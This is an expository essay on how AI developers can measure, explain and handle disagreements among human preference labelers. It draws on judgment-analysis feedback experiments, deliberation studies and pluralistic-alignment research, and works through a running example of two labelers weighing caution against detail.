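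The evidence on whether the subject of a task matters is mixed. Hammond and Brehmer found little sign in the early experiments that it affected conflict. In 1996, however, Milter, Darling and Mumpower found that changing only the cover story of a negotiation affected how well people reached efficient agreements. A method that works for rating job applicants may therefore work less well for rating answers about religion or abortion.

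Some support comes from outside the laboratory. Brehmer's 1976 review reported that many of the laboratory findings also appeared in real tasks, and Balke, Hammond and Meyer's 1973 work on labor-management relations suggested that cognitive feedback could help reduce conflict faster. These results make it more plausible that real disputes also combine different weights with inconsistency, but they are much weaker evidence that showing people their weights would change values they have held for years.

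The table shows what a developer could gain, under different assumptions, if feedback brought Ruth and Omar to levels like those in Sengupta and Te'eni's experiment. It starts from Ruth and Omar's logistic weights and uses the earlier arcsine formula.

| What changes | G | Each person's R | Pairs on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.47 | 0.75 | 59% |
| Only consistency | 0.47 | 0.92 | 63% |
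| Only weights | 0.95 | 0.75 | 68% |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.92 | 80% |

If labelers respond to profiles by becoming more consistent while keeping their values, the second row is the best guess, and the agreement rate will barely change. The labels would still be better, because they would have less noise and the remaining disagreement would reflect what Ruth and Omar actually want. The last row would look much more impressive, but it could mean that one of them had deferred to the other.

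A useful trial would randomly assign groups of labelers to one of three conditions: no discussion, a discussion in which they see each other's choices, or the same discussion with shared profiles. Both discussions should have the same facilitator, agenda and length. Afterward, everyone would judge new pairs alone, with no profile or prediction on the screen, and some pairs would appear twice. The researchers would report G, R, repeat reliability and agreement for each condition.

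The trial would need about 64 groups per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation between two conditions. With three labelers per group and three conditions, that is about 576 people, far more than Sengupta and Te'eni had but less than a fifth of the number who worked on Community Alignment.

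## Does the feedback improve judgment and discussion?

In a trial like the one just described, shared profiles could raise agreement but make the labels worse. For example, two labelers might estimate how many factual errors each response contains, with each labeler's estimates correlating with the true count at 0.60. If their estimates are related only through the true count, they correlate with each other at 0.36, and their average correlates with the true count at about 0.73. If a discussion then raises the correlation between the labelers to 0.90 without making either more accurate, their average correlates with the true count at only about 0.62, because the labelers now tend to make the same mistakes and averaging cancels fewer of them.

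Agreement can be just as misleading on questions of value, where Omar might match Ruth's choices only because he has stopped arguing. A study of feedback therefore needs other measures as well:

| Measure | How to test it with labelers | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare labels with known answers to factual questions | The "answer" may be the developer's opinion |
| Predicting another person | Have Ruth predict Omar's choices on new pairs | She can do fairly well by assuming he is like her |
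| Reasons exchanged | Count the distinct reasons people raise | More reasons may not mean better ones |
| Minority views retained | Check who still holds the minority view in private | A written summary can include a view that people have dropped |
| Stability of changed views | Have people judge new pairs weeks later | Choices also vary without any feedback |

Cognitive-feedback research has concentrated on accuracy, and its results there are discouraging for anyone who plans to show labelers only their own weights.

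### Three kinds of cognitive feedback

A 1989 review by William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor divided cognitive feedback into three components. If the job is to judge whether answers are factually accurate, they might look like this:

- *Task information* describes the problem: "Longer answers are no more accurate than short ones."
- *Cognitive information* describes the person's own judgment policy: "You tend to rate longer answers as more accurate."
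- *Functional validity information* describes the match between them: "Your ratings correlate with actual accuracy at 0.40."

Todd and Hammond's 1965 procedure combined all three components. According to Dhami and Mumpower, participants received the information about cues described earlier and also learned how accurate their judgments were. They did better than people who received only outcome feedback, but this comparison can't show which component helped.

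The 1989 review concluded that task information was probably the component of feedback that helped. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) tested this in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* with 133 students, who predicted how many games major league baseball teams would win. The students returned a week later, received one of four combinations of feedback or none, and made the predictions again. Every group that received task information did better than the group without feedback. Students who received only cognitive information never did better than those without feedback, and adding cognitive or functional validity information to task information brought no further improvement.

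With about 27 students per condition, a simple comparison of two conditions would detect an effect of half a standard deviation less than half the time, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from cognitive information. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, 1994) repeated the task with 323 students and again found that task information was necessary for improvement. Every student received some kind of feedback this time, so the results are evidence that cognitive information is worse than task information, but weaker evidence that it is useless. Students did about equally well with numbers and graphs, so redesigning the charts probably won't fix uninformative feedback.

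In Adelman (1981), cognitive feedback led to greater accuracy than outcome feedback when people couldn't tell from a task's content how the task worked. This is indirect evidence that the feedback helped mainly by supplying missing facts about the task.

These results also help explain a disagreement among researchers. In 2021, Doherty and colleagues wrote that feedback about a person's own policy is much more effective than outcome feedback for learning complex tasks. But in many of the experiments that gave cognitive feedback its reputation, including Todd and Hammond's, people also received task information.

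### The meta-analysis

Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 249 task environments, meaning particular sets of cues and answers that people had to judge. They too found that task information was more useful than feedback about a person's judgment policy alone. A working-paper version, which covered 259 environments, gives a breakdown for experiments in which people could learn. The figures below are for G multiplied by R, which is roughly the accuracy a person would reach if the cues predicted the answer perfectly. (G here compares a person's fitted policy with the correct one, not with another person's.)

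| Feedback | Environments | Average at start | Average gain | Implied average at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Outcome | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Cognitive | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Some environments appear in more than one row. Task information has the largest gain, but people who received it also started lowest, and they finished no higher than anyone else. Karelaia and Hogarth therefore used regressions that controlled for the starting level and features of the task. Task information was associated with an extra gain of about 0.10, while outcome feedback and cognitive feedback were associated with no significant gain. Even task information had no significant effect on accuracy itself, the correlation between people's judgments and the right answers.

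The meta-analysis compares different experiments, which varied in more ways than a regression can correct for, so it is weaker support for task information than a summary of its conclusions suggests. Balzer's experiments are better evidence on this point because they assigned people to conditions at random, although they used only one task.

Knowing one's own policy should still be able to help in one way, by making a person more consistent. Accuracy is roughly G × R × the predictability of the task, where G is how well the person's weights match the best weights for the task and R is the person's consistency. Karelaia and Hogarth found averages of 0.81 for G and 0.79 for predictability. With those values, raising R from 0.76 to 0.91, the difference between the conditions in the third block of Sengupta and Te'eni's experiment, would raise accuracy from about 0.49 to 0.58. If the person's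 weights were badly wrong, greater consistency would add almost nothing to accuracy.

Balzer's students may have missed this benefit because they received feedback before repeating the task, whereas Sengupta and Te'eni's could see their policies' predictions while they worked. A computer could go further and make the judgments itself by applying each person's fitted policy. Karelaia and Hogarth's averages imply that this would raise accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64, though they note that a fair test requires new cases. With preference labels, however, the computer would discard every reaction that the cues don't cover, such as Omar's dislike of flattery.

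### Labels without an answer key

For value-laden labels, a developer can't supply task information, the component of feedback that produced most of the improvement in these experiments. Profiles can still be useful for such labels. A student predicting baseball wins who learns that she relies heavily on batting averages has no reason to change unless she also knows how well batting averages predict wins. Omar doesn't need an outside fact of that kind to decide how much he wants length to count. If he learns that he usually picks the longer response, he can try to change the habit or keep it, depending on whether he thinks it's right.

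This suggests a different test, in which each labeler sets the standard. Before showing any feedback, the analyst could ask labelers how much they want each cue to count, then measure whether their fitted weights on new pairs move closer to those goals after the feedback. The stated goals are unreliable because people tend to give weights that sound respectable. Labelers should therefore be free to revise them after seeing their profiles, as the food charity's volunteer did when he decided that an organization's size shouldn't matter. The analyst should record both the original and revised goals, because otherwise a labeler who adopted the fitted weights as a goal would count as having improved.

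Accuracy remains the right test for some labels. If labelers are meant to choose as the developers would, the developers can fit a policy to their own staff's choices and show it to labelers as task information. For factual questions, they can check a sample of responses and show labelers which cues predict errors. A labeler who trusts long answers would benefit from learning that they contain as many mistakes as short ones. But the report should keep information about accuracy separate from information about values, or labelers may mistake a statement about what predicts accuracy for an instruction about what to prefer.

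### Predicting what the other person will choose

Disputes over values can involve factual mistakes about the other side. After a bitter three-month strike at Dow Chemical in 1971, Balke, Hammond and Meyer had some of the original negotiators reenact the talks. Doherty and colleagues describe how three negotiators from each side rated 25 possible contracts, which differed in length, pay, the use of operators and the number of strikers the company would recall. The negotiators also estimated how much weight they and a counterpart gave to each issue.

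The negotiators had known each other for years and were confident that they understood their counterparts' policies, but the researchers concluded that they were wrong. Two of the three pairs then saw the fitted weights on a computer display. This left only one pair for comparison, so the study is much better evidence that people misunderstand each other than that the display corrected the misunderstanding.

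If Ruth predicts Omar's choices on new pairs, her score should be compared with a baseline, because she would often be right by predicting whichever response her own policy favors. With their logistic weights and uncorrelated cues, the arcsine formula implies that she would get about 61% right this way. Even if she knew Omar's policy perfectly, she would get only about 77% right, because he is inconsistent. A score of 65% would therefore show that she understood little about how he differs from her. The pairs on which their policies conflict are the most informative, since on those pairs she would be wrong more often than not if she assumed he shared her preferences.

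The best evidence that this kind of understanding has practical value comes from a negotiation experiment. In *Social judgment, feedback, and interpersonal learning in negotiation* (Thompson and DeHarpport, 1994), pairs of people completed four bargaining tasks. After each task, some people received a full account of their opponent's interests, some learned only the opponent's final outcome, and others learned nothing about the opponent. Those who received the full account judged their opponents' interests more accurately in later tasks and reached agreements that were better for both sides, while learning only the outcome improved neither accuracy nor agreements.

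Such agreements are possible because two people's priorities can differ without being opposed. Suppose Ruth and Omar each assume that any gain for the other is a loss for them, and settle for a response with half a unit of caution and half a unit of detail. With weights of 2 and 0.5, that response is worth 1.25 to each, while one with a full unit of both is worth 2.5 to each. They could miss the better response if they saw only each other's choices, because Omar's preference for D over C looks like opposition to warnings.

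Negotiation is closely comparable to labeling, since a label is a kind of outcome and a set of weights describes someone's interests. However, bargaining experiments usually assign people payoffs that the researchers can describe exactly, while Omar's fitted policy is only an estimate and may be wrong. Negotiators also have a reason to use what they learn, because they have to reach an agreement. Feedback will probably help labelers less unless they also have a joint decision to make.

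Predictions would be easier to study if the analyst asked labelers to predict the choices of a simulated labeler with known weights. Every participant would face the same task, and the analyst would know what there was to learn. Thompson used a similar design in *A method for examining learning in negotiation*, where people negotiated with a computer program that they believed was another person. The analyst should instead tell participants that the labeler is simulated, since deception would make them less likely to trust profiles of real colleagues.

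### Which disputes discussion resolves

Labelers can also learn why they disagree by talking, which doesn't require fitted weights. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied this with 316 online workers on two tasks. For one task, workers decided whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, without a definition of sarcasm. For the other, they followed a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. The main procedure had four steps:

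1. Each worker labeled ten texts alone, highlighted evidence and predicted whether others would agree.
2. Software formed groups of three in which one worker disagreed with the other two.
3. The group discussed the text in two rounds of online chat.
4. Each worker privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable."

Workers were poor at predicting disagreement. Their predictions had a balanced accuracy of 61% on the task with a written definition, where guessing would give 50%, and were no better than chance on sarcasm. These results support testing people's understanding of each other directly.

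The researchers analyzed 308 groups and counted a case as resolved if everyone ended with the same label. Groups were less likely to resolve a case when more of their members blamed the disagreement on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. Other things being equal, the odds of resolving a case were about a ninth as high if every member blamed personal taste as if nobody did.

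This suggests that Ruth and Omar shouldn't expect discussion to resolve a difference in values. But workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it. Once the analysis took these explanations into account, disputes over sarcasm were no harder to resolve than disputes over places, and the estimate suggested they were slightly easier. The reason for a dispute seems to be a better guide than its general subject to whether discussion will resolve it.

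Discussion also improved accuracy. On the 25 sentences with known answers, workers who discussed a case did better than those who only looked at it again or saw how others had voted. Seeing the votes made no detectable difference, but with only 26 people in that condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Schaekermann and colleagues also left "irresolvable" labels out of the accuracy scores, which could make discussion look better if workers used that option on cases they would otherwise have got wrong. Still, the result is a good reason not to show Ruth only that Omar disagrees. A profile would give her more information than a vote, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it could replace a conversation.

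*Cicero* (2018) reported similar benefits from back-and-forth discussion, which raised individual accuracy on a difficult language task by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for an earlier system in which workers exchanged arguments only once. The discussions cost more. The system also trained workers to recognize and combine good arguments, so some of the improvement may come from the training. Like the sentences about places, this task had right answers.

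Schaekermann and colleagues also found that groups whose members wrote similar amounts were less likely to resolve their disagreement, and less likely to be correct when they did. This may be because a person with a decisive argument writes more and quickly persuades the others. When nobody has such an argument, the discussion continues and the members contribute more evenly. A project that scored discussions on equal participation, a common sign of a good discussion, could therefore reward the less productive ones.

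Their evidence on minority views is harder to interpret. When a group began split two to one, everyone ended up accepting the majority's label about half the time. The researchers took this as a sign that their method discouraged groupthink. The other half includes both unresolved cases and cases the minority won, so the figure doesn't show how often one person persuaded two. They also offered a bonus when the whole group chose the correct answer, which gave a lone dissenter some reason to go along with the others.

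Instructions can create similar pressure. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) asked people for ranges instead of single ratings, which helps separate items that one person finds ambiguous from items on which two confident people disagree. The discussion screen then told them that their goal was to resolve their differences, so any agreement they reached may partly reflect compliance. Asking each person to find out why the other chose differently would suit labels about values better.

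### AI-written group statements

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest recent experiments on deliberation, in which 5,734 people in the United Kingdom used a system called the Habermas Machine instead of talking to each other. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion. A language model drafted group statements, a personalized reward model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule chose among them. Members then ranked several statements and criticized the winner, and the system wrote revised versions.

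Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, with some training and a bonus for popular statements, so the result doesn't show that the system beats professionals. The comparison also left out the criticism stage. In separate tests, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. In a further experiment, revisions based on people's criticisms did better than revisions written without them, which suggests that the content of the criticisms mattered.

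Participants' own positions on the issues also moved closer together after they used the system, but not after they exchanged opinions directly. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group that agreed and disagreed with a position. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and the score rises to 60 if one person in the minority changes sides. The increase is the same whether that person heard a better argument or simply wanted to side with the majority.

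In a later discussion of the results, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the first statements represented majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the criticism stage, the statements gave minority opinions more than a proportional share, yet support for the majority position rose among participants. A developer who read only the final statements could think minority views had gained support when fewer people held them.

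*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximize agreement may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas did not think discussion should be organized around reaching consensus. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a 2025 letter to *Science* that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was more objective than it was, according to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the AI ethics research group MINT. A fitted profile carries the same risk, since Ruth may accept a chart of her weights because a computer produced it.

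The Habermas Machine is an unusually clear case of modeling people's differences without showing them. Its reward model predicts what each member will like, but members see only the group statement, so they can endorse it without learning anything about each other's priorities. Ruth and Omar might both approve of "Medical answers should be informative and appropriately cautious," then go back to choosing different responses. To test whether the statement had changed anything, an analyst would need to give them new pairs in which caution and detail conflict. The study is good evidence that AI can write statements that people with different opinions accept, but it can't show whether seeing each other's judgment policies would help them understand or resolve a difference.

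### Adding missing reasons

An AI system can also add to a discussion without trying to settle it. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that introduced arguments nobody had yet made. On the main measure, participants themselves mentioned more distinct arguments than in discussions without the bot, even when they knew the bot was an AI.

Classic conformity experiments gave the researchers another reason to expect a benefit. People often went along with a majority that was obviously wrong, but were much less likely to when one other person dissented. An argument from a bot might similarly make it easier for someone to voice an unpopular opinion. But seeing other people's positions could have the opposite effect. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues describe how people in a minority may shift toward what they perceive as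 the group's norm. Showing labelers a group average carries the same risk.

A bot could point out to labelers that nobody has mentioned how a frightened user might read a long list of warnings. This requires no profiles and reveals nothing about any individual, so it wouldn't tell Ruth which arguments Omar finds important. A profile and a list of missing reasons therefore provide different information, and a trial that introduced both at once couldn't show which one had helped.

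### Whether a changed view lasts

A change of mind should last after the discussion ends. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tested this in two randomized trials with 811 and 838 Americans. In the first, a chatbot persuaded people to moderate their views on US support for Ukraine and reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points. The effects lasted at least a month. The chatbot did about as well as paid human persuaders and ordinary written text, so its conversational format added little to the main result.

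A month is a harder test than most of the feedback experiments used, since they measured people soon after the display or discussion. But the chatbot was designed to move people toward a moderate position, so a lasting shift shows that it persuaded them, not that they reasoned well or reached a better view. Omar's weights could also stay changed for months because a supervisor had made clear which choices were acceptable.

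Another approach is to compare the direction of the change with the direction opinions take in careful deliberation. In the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the designers of DeliberationBench, a 2026 benchmark, propose deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, a sample of the public receives balanced information and discusses an issue before giving an opinion. When 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with AI models, their opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of earlier poll participants. The comparison uses average changes, which can hide individual changes in opposite directions. If Ruth moved toward detail and Omar moved equally far toward caution, the average wouldn't change.

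No such standard exists for most preference labels, although a developer could create one by having a separate group of labelers discuss some cases at length. The developer would still need to measure individual labelers and allow for ordinary inconsistency. Suppose Ruth normally changes her answer on 30% of repeated pairs, and a month after seeing Omar's profile she changes it on 36%. Most of those changes would probably have happened anyway. Because people may be less consistent over a month than within one session, a comparison group should judge the same pairs a month apart without seeing any profiles. If Ruth's weights have shifted by more than that group's normally do, the analyst can ask her whether she prefers her new way of choosing.

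## Deciding what to do with a disagreement once it is visible

A developer who finds that Ruth and Omar weigh caution differently still has to train the model on something. The right response depends on why they differ, which their fitted weights don't show. An analyst can narrow it down by asking these questions in order:

1. Does the difference survive repeated pairs and new ones? If Ruth and Omar contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, or the gap disappears on new pairs, the cause is probably inconsistency or chance. The developer can retrain the labelers, shorten their sessions or collect more labels per pair.
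2. Do they read the instructions the same way? The analyst can ask each of them what "helpful" requires here, then show them each other's answers. If either would happily have used the other's reading, the developer should rewrite the guideline and test it on new pairs.
3. Do they expect the responses to have different effects? The analyst can ask each of them what users would do after reading a warning, then have them judge new pairs while assuming the same answer. If their choices now match, the developer should look for evidence about what users actually do.
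4. Does the difference remain? Then it is probably a difference in values, and somebody has to make an explicit choice.

Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish legitimate variation from errors such as misread instructions or misclicks, which better training, guidelines or interfaces can reduce.

The second question is the easiest to get wrong because clarifying a vague rule can mean choosing between values. A new rule like "warn only about serious interactions" might make Ruth's and Omar's labels match even if Ruth thinks it is a bad rule. Developers are often entitled to settle a disagreement this way, but they should record that they made a decision, not that they corrected a misunderstanding.

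### Different weights with the same values

Ruth's weight for caution is 2 and Omar's is 0.5. She may care more about safety, or they may care about it equally and disagree about whether warnings work.

Suppose 1,000 people read an answer about ibuprofen, and a warning costs each of them one unit of time and worry. Ruth and Omar both think that preventing one serious reaction is worth 300 units. Ruth believes the warning would prevent ten reactions. Omar thinks most people skip warnings, so he expects it to prevent five. If a labeler's weight for caution is the net benefit per reader, then:

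Ruth: (10 × 300 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 2

Omar: (5 × 300 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.5

A third labeler, Lena, agrees with Omar that the warning would prevent five reactions, but she thinks preventing each one is worth 600 units. Her weight is (5 × 600 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 2, the same as Ruth's. If a good study then found that such warnings prevent five reactions per 1,000 readers, Ruth should move to 0.5 and agree with Omar, while Lena should stay at 2. A developer who had sorted labelers by their weights would have grouped Ruth with the wrong person. (Ruth and Omar's difference over detail would need its own explanation.)

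Real disputes can also combine different preferences with different factual beliefs. In *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts*, Smart, Morral and Schell (2021) asked 173 people with a professional interest in US gun policy how much they favored 19 policies and what effect each policy would have on ten outcomes. The researchers sorted them by the policies they favored into a "permissive" group of 26 and a "restrictive" group of 147. Typical members of the two groups expected opposite effects on gun homicides from three policies, including stand-your-ground laws. The median permissive expert thought that acquiring a gun lowers the owner's homicide risk by 25%, while the median restrictive expert thought it raises the risk by 10%.

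These answers don't show that the beliefs came first, because people may believe whatever supports the policy they already like. The survey's format is still worth copying because it let respondents say that a policy would make an outcome worse, whereas other surveys had often let people report only an improvement. Labelers should likewise be able to say that a warning would do harm, for instance by scaring people away from a drug they need.

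### The Denver police and their bullets

The best-known attempt to settle a dispute by separating facts from values is Hammond and Adelman's 1976 study of police ammunition. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes it in detail. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets because they thought them too unlikely to stop an armed person from shooting back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused far worse injuries. The proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned them.

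Both sides recruited ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. As a result, officials and citizens were making technical claims they weren't qualified to make, and the experts were in effect making policy. Hammond and Adelman divided up the work differently:

1. The policymakers identified what mattered to them: stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders.
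2. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each of these dimensions.
3. The policymakers could not agree on how much each dimension should count, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights.
4. Hammond and Adelman combined the weights with the experts' ratings to choose a bullet.

The chosen bullet had more stopping effectiveness than the one in use and was less likely to injure people seriously or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the chief's hollow-point. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

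The experts' ratings made this possible by showing that a bullet could be more effective without being more harmful. Serious injury and danger to bystanders depended mostly on how far a bullet penetrated, while stopping effectiveness depended mostly on the width of the entry wound.

The parties in the Denver bullet dispute never agreed on the weights, although people often cite it as a case of resolving a conflict over values. They could reject the old bullet without agreeing, because the new one was better on all three dimensions. The weights did affect which replacement won. But Dawes notes that only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping effectiveness and harm and better on one. Any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight.

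Equal weights weren't neutral either. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so harm counted roughly twice as much as stopping effectiveness. A labeling project that gave equal weight to "caution," "number of warnings" and "detail" would favor caution in the same way.

Before negotiating over how to weigh caution against detail, a developer should check whether the model can write a response that is both more cautious and more detailed than the ones Ruth and Omar disagree about. Their weights matter only when improving one quality means giving up some of the other, as it might in an answer that has to be short.

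### Where facts and values mix

According to Dhami and Mumpower, Adelman later generalized from this kind of work that policymakers should be responsible for value judgments and technical experts for factual ones, and that an explicit method should combine the two. This division is harder to maintain than it sounds.

Choosing the dimensions is a value judgment. The bullet ratings in Denver would not have addressed someone's worry about which people the police were likely to shoot. Similarly, if nobody on a labeling project lists the effect of warnings on anxious users, the analysis will leave this effect out.

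Experts also bring values into their factual judgments when they decide how much evidence is enough. A pharmacist who calls a warning "necessary" is combining an estimate of the risk with a view about how much risk is acceptable. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* argues that people fail to separate fact from value partly because they don't handle uncertainty explicitly. The pharmacist could instead estimate that between two and ten readers in 1,000 would have a serious reaction, and let others decide whether that justifies a warning. This makes the decision about acceptable risk explicit, but the pharmacist still has to choose which studies to trust. MacCoun's *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* reviews evidence that both motives and ordinary reasoning errors can bias that choice.

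Separating facts from values is still useful if it changes what people do next, which an analyst can test. Before anyone looks up the evidence, Omar should say what finding would lead him to give warnings more weight, and Ruth should say what would lead her to give them less. If a study produces the result Omar named and he then finds a new reason to dislike warnings, his belief that people skip them probably wasn't the main reason for his choices.

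### Whose judgment the labels represent

Even when the cause of a disagreement is clear, the right response depends on the labelers' role. Coyne calls the three roles introduced earlier *extension*, *evidence* and *authority*, and divides *evidence* into evidence about facts and evidence about a community's preferences. The table applies these roles to Ruth and Omar.

| Role | What their difference means | Response |
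|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | At least one has misjudged what the designers want | The designers say how much caution they want, then retrain or replace labelers who depart from it |
| Evidence about facts | At least one is mistaken | Consult studies or people with relevant expertise |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | Each may be typical of part of the community | Survey a representative sample and keep the percentages |
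| Authority | Both have a say in the result | Follow a fair procedure and accept its outcome, even if the designers dislike it |

The roles also require different quality checks. Comparing labels with the designers' own answers suits the first role. High agreement between labelers is a reasonable goal in the first two, where there is a single target. But Coyne argues that it is an inappropriate goal in the last two, because a varied population has no reason to agree.

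OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project is a fairly consistent example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and their hiring process favored labelers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. The same filter would defeat the purpose of a project that claimed to represent the public. Coyne calls such a mismatch between a developer's public account and its actual process *misattribution*. It can make labelers appear responsible for decisions the developer made.

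Being hired to compare responses doesn't give Ruth and Omar the right to decide how much risk other people should take. According to Coyne, labelers could gain some authority if they belonged to a random or representative group and the developer agreed to be bound by the group's decisions. Ordinary labeling projects probably meet neither condition, so their developers shouldn't describe the results as a public decision.

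Coyne recommends choosing the labelers' role separately for each kind of question. The developer can decide whether the model sounds excited or neutral, since this is largely product design. Labelers should provide evidence about facts when the question is whether a dosage is right, and about a community's standards when it is whether a word is offensive. Political controversies are the best candidates for the authority role. A single medical answer can raise several of these questions, so Coyne proposes collecting labels on each quality through a separate process.

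That would help with much of a medical answer, but not with Ruth and Omar's main disagreement, which is about how much caution is worth giving up for more detail. They could score both qualities identically and still choose different responses. Coyne acknowledges this and replies that designers should ask which of the three roles ought to settle such trade-offs, a question they would still have to answer before training the model.

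### Options for a difference in values

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways for a system to reflect different values. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the range of reasonable responses, a *steerable* one can adopt a chosen perspective, and a *distributional* one matches the distribution of views in a population. A distributional model could be useful for simulating a survey but would be a strange choice for medical advice. If 60% of people wanted a warning, the model would give one to a random 60% of users.

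A developer also has to decide who chooses the weights. There are five main options.

**Negotiated weights.** Ruth and Omar could agree to give caution and detail equal weight. If the two cues are uncorrelated and vary equally, the compromise would match Ruth's choices on about 83% of pairs, and Omar's equally often. Using Ruth's weights would match her choices on every pair and Omar's on 66%, which also averages 83%. Both options overrule the same number of choices in total, but the compromise divides them evenly between the labelers and mostly overrules weaker preferences. If pairs are weighted by strength of preference, the compromise gives each labeler 86% of the improvement over random selection that their own weights would bring. Ruth's weights would give her 100% and Omar 47%.

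Small differences in weights are rarely worth a long negotiation. Dawes points out that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 even when X and Y are uncorrelated, but he adds that weights matter this little only when the cues are not negatively correlated. If more cautious responses tended to be less detailed, with a correlation of −0.6, the compromise would give Ruth and Omar only 64% of the possible improvement instead of 86%.

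**A vote** suits yes-or-no questions about rules, such as whether every response about a prescription drug must mention serious interactions. Voting on individual responses raises the problems with Borda count described earlier. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify to the losers when people vote on many issues and have a chance of winning some of them. That justification is weak if 55% of labelers share Ruth's weights, because they could win every vote about caution.

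**Separate models for groups** work only if people within a group want similar things. Grouping labelers by their fitted weights makes more sense than grouping them by age or politics, but a new user has no fitted weights, so the developer would need another way to assign that person to a group.

**User choice.** Users could choose between brief and full explanations. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as a form of steerable pluralism, but a system doesn't have to infer a preference that the user can state. Personalizing the weight for prose improved predictions only slightly in the study described earlier, so asking may work better. The case for user choice is strongest when the user bears the consequences, and weaker when someone else does, as when a parent turns off warnings and then asks about a child's medicine.

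The developer can choose the weights, publish them as the default and explain the choice. Xu and colleagues compare this kind of decision to a court ruling, which is binding but recorded along with the judges' dissents. The developer could similarly publish Omar's argument that long warnings go unread, so that a later review can test it.

The other options need a default too, because some users will never change a setting or belong to a clear group. For medical answers, a sensible combination would be a published default that always warns about serious interactions and a user setting for how much explanation follows.

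### What group-specific training changes

The most direct evidence on several of these choices comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized language models on different versions of the ratings.

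Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 5.0 points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.7 points. So the choice of labelers affects the finished model, though not by much here.

People within each group also agreed only moderately about toxicity, scoring 0.33 to 0.44 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on women's ratings would therefore still go against many women's judgments.

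How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with an untrained version of each model.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

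Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, and that developers don't have to trade safety for inclusion. The results are good evidence against discarding ratings, but they don't show that minority views have to stay separate. Averaging hides who disagreed just as majority voting does, yet it worked about as well as keeping every rating. The benefit seems to have come from using information from all the raters, including how strongly they felt. Training on five-point ratings also reduced toxicity more than training on the same ratings collapsed into two categories (−0.242 compared with −0.198). The poor result in the last row may be mostly due to a lack of data, since people disagreed about roughly 85% of responses.

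The clearest trade-off in the study was between reducing toxicity and improving emotional awareness. Training models on toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243. Training them on both qualities reduced it by only 0.159, with no detectable gain in emotional awareness over the toxicity-only models. A developer who adds a second goal to satisfy one group may therefore lose some progress on the first.

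An AI judge scored the finished models for toxicity. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applied a single standard where the participants disagreed. Men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did. The scores show which training method did best by the judge's standard, but not whether men or women had the better standard.

### The case for pooling anyway

Pooled training is often still the sensible choice, partly because it is cheaper. Coyne accepts that separate processes for separate qualities would take more computing power, and Xu and colleagues concede that preserving differences between labelers costs money. Estimating individual weights is more expensive still, since even the preference for prose over lists would take at least 180 comparisons from each person. To limit the cost, a developer can keep the labeler IDs, study a sample of labelers on a few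 important cues, and change the training only where it finds a large difference.

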